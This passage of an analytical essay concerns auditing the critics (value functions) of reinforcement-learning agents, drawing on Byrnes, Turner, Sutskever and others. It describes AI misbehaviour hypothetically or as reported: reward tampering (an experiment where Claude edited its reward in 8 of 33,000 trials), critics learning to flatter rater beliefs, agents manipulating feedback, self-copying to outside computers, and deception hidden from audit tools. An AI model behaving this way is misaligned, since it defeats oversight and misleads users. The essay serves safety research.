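- The past rewards may fit more than one critic. If an agent lost reward whenever people caught it lying, "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" both fit the record. They favour different plans when nobody is checking.
- The learning rule may credit the wrong cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but she was coming down with flu.
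- The rewards may create conflicting desires, such as eating candy and staying healthy, and one may eventually suppress the other.
- An agent that understands how it learns may interfere with the process. People do this when they put their phone across the room so that they will check it less.

The commenter suggested that the critic's predictions should never be catastrophically wrong, or only with very low probability. Byrnes proposed a narrower requirement for an agent that does nothing unless some plan scores above zero. Its critic would have to score every catastrophic plan below zero, but could rank the other plans badly. Even this requirement is hard to meet, because a critic that misses one catastrophic plan in 1,000 has about an even chance of missing at least one when the planner considers 700 of them.

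### Many agents have no critic to read

Developers normally discard PPO's critic after training, and GRPO doesn't use one. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that value functions don't play a very prominent role in current practice. Several groups tested better critics for language models in 2026, but mainly to help with training.

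If there is no critic, an auditor might look at the reward function instead. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't automatically become the agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and moving trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, since that would only train it to press the button more. A robot whose goal is clean rooms would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could replace that goal.

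Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward seekers. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but most people do not make that their aim. In 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, in which the actor learns without a world model.

The best reply is that such a method can itself produce a planner. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers, of which only the left usually gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network trained by the same method, but able to remember past rewards, switches to the right lever after about five failures, even though its weights have not changed.

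Bayes' rule shows why five failures might be enough. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network starts with odds of 1 to 999 that someone has swapped them. A failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 4. Five failures multiply them by 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

The second network responds to evidence about where the reward is, although it has no built-in critic or world model. This is a serious problem for an audit, because the agent may compute something like a value somewhere nobody has labelled. Searches for such hidden values, including the probes of language models described earlier, haven't yet shown that the signals they find serve as goals.

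In December 2025, Turner wrote that agents that pursue reward for its own sake were more likely than he had thought in 2022, because language models have already learned the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce such agents spontaneously. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That experiment tested only tampering. An agent could also choose ordinary actions because they lead to reward, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for this. The result is also weak evidence about later, more capable models.

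### When the critic defers to the planner

An agent's critic doesn't necessarily control its behavior. The CoinRun actor ran through the wall into states its critic rated lower. In Byrnes's design, the critic has much more control because it chooses between plans. But the planner and the world model are more capable than the critic, and they determine which plans it evaluates and how those plans appear to it.

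Byrnes has described the critic as roughly a weighted sum over the concepts in a plan:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c measures how active a concept is, and each w is a weight the critic has learned from past rewards. In his example, a tired person wants candy from a locked cabinet. Suppose "eating candy" has a weight of +1 and "standing up" has a weight of −0.3. If the person is sure they can pick the lock, the candy concept is fully active and the plan scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If success seems unlikely, the candy concept's activation might be only 0.2, which gives a score of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The world model predicts whether the plan would work, and the critic rates how desirable the result would be.

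A commenter objected that this overestimates the critic's role in a very capable agent. The world model may learn to predict how well a plan serves the agent's goals, and the critic may learn that relying on this prediction leads to reward. The critic would then only repeat the world model's prediction. An auditor would find a large positive weight on the concept "this serves my goals" but would have to look elsewhere to learn what the goals were. In a more troubling version, the planner has its own goals and proposes plans that the critic scores highly for the wrong reasons.

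Byrnes replied that the critic never stops learning from reward. If someone with depression puts on jazz and gets no pleasure from it, the critic lowers its score for jazz. It would likewise stop relying on the world model's judgement if that judgement stopped leading to reward. He also argued that a goal with no connection to reward would not motivate action. A person could declare a goal of maximising the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons, but they would feel no urge to pursue it. He thought a second planner was unlikely to be hidden in the world model, because developers would design that component to search for good predictions rather than arbitrary programs.

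The commenter conceded part of this but still held that the world model would do most of the long-term optimisation. Byrnes's reply is convincing for goals the agent pursues often, since reward can correct them. It is weaker for a plan the agent carries out only once, because reward can correct the critic's mistake only afterwards.

### Should designers avoid evaluators altogether?

Turner has a more general objection to designs in which an actor searches for plans that an evaluator will score highly. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train an evaluator to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce and an actor to find the highest-scoring plan. Even if this training works perfectly, the actor is searching for high scores rather than diamonds, so it will favor plans that the evaluator overrates, a form of the optimizer's curse. Developers would need an evaluator with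 no exploitable errors, and Turner thinks they should avoid designs that require one. He would prefer an agent whose learned values shape its thinking directly, so that it has no reason to search for plans that exploit errors in its own judgment. For instance, people who care about their dogs don't usually look for the best way to convince themselves that the dogs are happy.

Critics of this argument think it moves the problem without solving it. An agent with built-in values still has to compare plans, and those values can be wrong, just as an evaluator can. Considering only two or three plans isn't automatically safer, because some earlier process selected them. The agent also judges by its own standards what counts as fooling itself, so it might consider a plan a clever solution when its programmers would call it an exploit.

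Turner responded that the two designs differ even when every part works as intended. An AI that cares about diamonds makes them, whereas an actor that cares about scores produces high scores, even if the evaluator cares about diamonds. The distinction is clear in principle, but he hasn't shown how to reliably train an AI that cares about diamonds.

The evidence from Go supports his concern about evaluators, since years of repairs to KataGo didn't stop new attackers. But search with an evaluator also helps make KataGo very strong in ordinary play, so developers have good reason to keep using it. Byrnes doesn't recommend his design either, but he studies it because he expects people to build it.

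### Reading the critic

A January 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that people would ideally look inside the critic and work out what function it computes. Its author doubts that interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, will make this possible in time, and so tries to predict what a critic would learn based on how developers train it.

Its example is a chatbot with separate components, unlike current language models. A world model predicts how the user will reply, and a critic reads the world model's activations. People rate the chatbot's answers, partly for honesty, and the critic learns to predict the ratings. The critic could learn to check whether an answer matches what the world model represents as true. But the world model also represents what the user believes, because it needs this to predict the reply. The critic could learn to check answers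 against the user's beliefs instead, and that check is about as simple and predicts the ratings better.

Suppose the world model is always right and the human rater is wrong about 5 questions in 100. If ratings depend only on whether an answer looks true to the rater, a critic that checks for truth predicts 95 ratings correctly, while one that checks for agreement with the rater predicts all 100. Training therefore favours the second critic. Both critics give the same scores on the 95 questions the rater gets right, so an audit using ordinary questions would probably miss the difference. The auditor would need questions that the world model gets right and the rater gets wrong.

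One reason for optimism about reading AI systems is that the world's structure may lead different minds to form similar concepts. "Tree" is a useful concept for almost anyone who studies the Earth's surface. A commenter on the post pointed out that this applies mainly to the world model. The critic is trained to model the reward signal, not the world, and that signal depends on what the raters or the code happened to reward. Another commenter replied that the critic still builds on the world model's concepts, so it is biased towards using them, though not necessarily in a simple way. An auditor might therefore recognise every concept the critic uses and still not understand how it combines them. This happened on a small scale in CoinRun, where researchers could label the object detectors but some had unexpected effects on the value estimate.

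Sutskever's remarks suggest that a value function could be simpler than this. He told Patel that emotions resemble a value function and might be simple enough for people to map out. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions built in by evolution help guide human choices. But a critic that learns everything from reward might be far more complicated.

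A high score is ambiguous even if an auditor can read it perfectly. In the corridor example, the first cell has a high value only because it leads to the exit. A high score for money could mean that the agent will use money for some task or accumulate it for its own sake. Byrnes thinks the human brain has no built-in distinction between means and ends. He gives the example of an AI meant to do what its programmer wants. If the programmer wants to solve climate change, the AI may come to pursue that as an end in itself, even if the programmer later objects.

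The reward can contain the same confusion of means with ends before the critic learns anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. An auditor could try to separate the two by testing the critic on cases where the means no longer leads to the end. For example, if the critic still gives a high score to a smaller laser in an imagined world where no one could use it to build a microscope, it is treating the laser as an end. The Crafter experiments changed one object at a time in a similar way, but inventing a consistent world for a much more capable agent would be harder.

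### Plans unlike anything in training

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed agents that learn mainly from their own experience. A neural network would turn measurements of the world into a reward that suits the user's request. If the user asked to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's feedback would adjust the reward over time.

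Byrnes responded with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Part of his criticism concerns the reward itself. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could raise it by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. Using user feedback to choose between possible rewards doesn't help if every option has a similar flaw. Silver had argued in a podcast that feedback would help, because a system that notices people's distress could change course. Byrnes replied that the agent could instead force or manipulate people into giving good feedback.

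His other criticism, which bears directly on the audit, is that the agent judges new plans with its critic, which is least reliable for plans unlike those in its experience, as inventive plans often are. Reward corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out a plan. That is soon enough for most mistakes, but it may be too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to outside computers or edit its own reward function.

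Byrnes uses addictive drugs to illustrate how far a critic can depart from reward. Some people refuse to try a drug that would be rewarding because they expect addiction to be bad. Some who are already addicted take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which in effect changes their own reward function. This is sensible from their point of view, but the same behaviour in an agent would alarm a programmer who relied on the reward function to control it.

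The agent's concepts can also change after an audit. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been helpful for seven years and then adopts a new philosophy in which everything is conscious. When it applies its old values to this philosophy, it may no longer value human lives above those of ants. Auditing its critic beforehand might not have revealed this. If the critic keeps learning during use, as Byrnes expects, auditors would have to repeat their work regularly. A commenter on his post doubted that developers would need continual learning, arguing that a network with enough varied training can learn new ideas without changing its weights. Freezing the critic would keep an audit valid for longer, but the agent could still meet ideas that the auditors had never tested.

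### What wider use of critics would change

Sutskever told Patel that he fully expects developers to use value functions. If a model spends a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem and then concludes that the approach is unpromising, a value function can turn that conclusion into a training signal for the decision to try it. He also thinks developers could do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. If so, developers could take longer to build an equally capable model without a critic, even if having one would make auditing easier. Regulators or safety teams therefore could not assume that capable systems would have a critic.

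The benefit for oversight would depend on whether developers kept the critic after training and used it to choose actions. If an agent drops a plan when the critic's score falls, auditors could record that score at each decision. They could then look for plans that score highly but that people would reject, and compare the scores with what happens afterwards.

Wider use would also give critic errors more influence over behaviour. Sutskever considers the human value function very robust, with a few exceptions around addiction, but says hunger guides people badly where food is abundant. Both failures occur in conditions very different from those in which human drives evolved. Developers can't assume that a critic trained on a limited set of tasks would be as robust as the human value function.

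Auditors would also need to keep their methods separate from training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output is largely independent of its training goal. Suppose an auditing tool flags a critic for giving high scores to deception, and the developers retrain the critic until the warning disappears. The critic may have stopped favouring deception, or it may now represent deception in a form the tool doesn't recognise. To tell which, the auditors would need a second test that played no part in the retraining.
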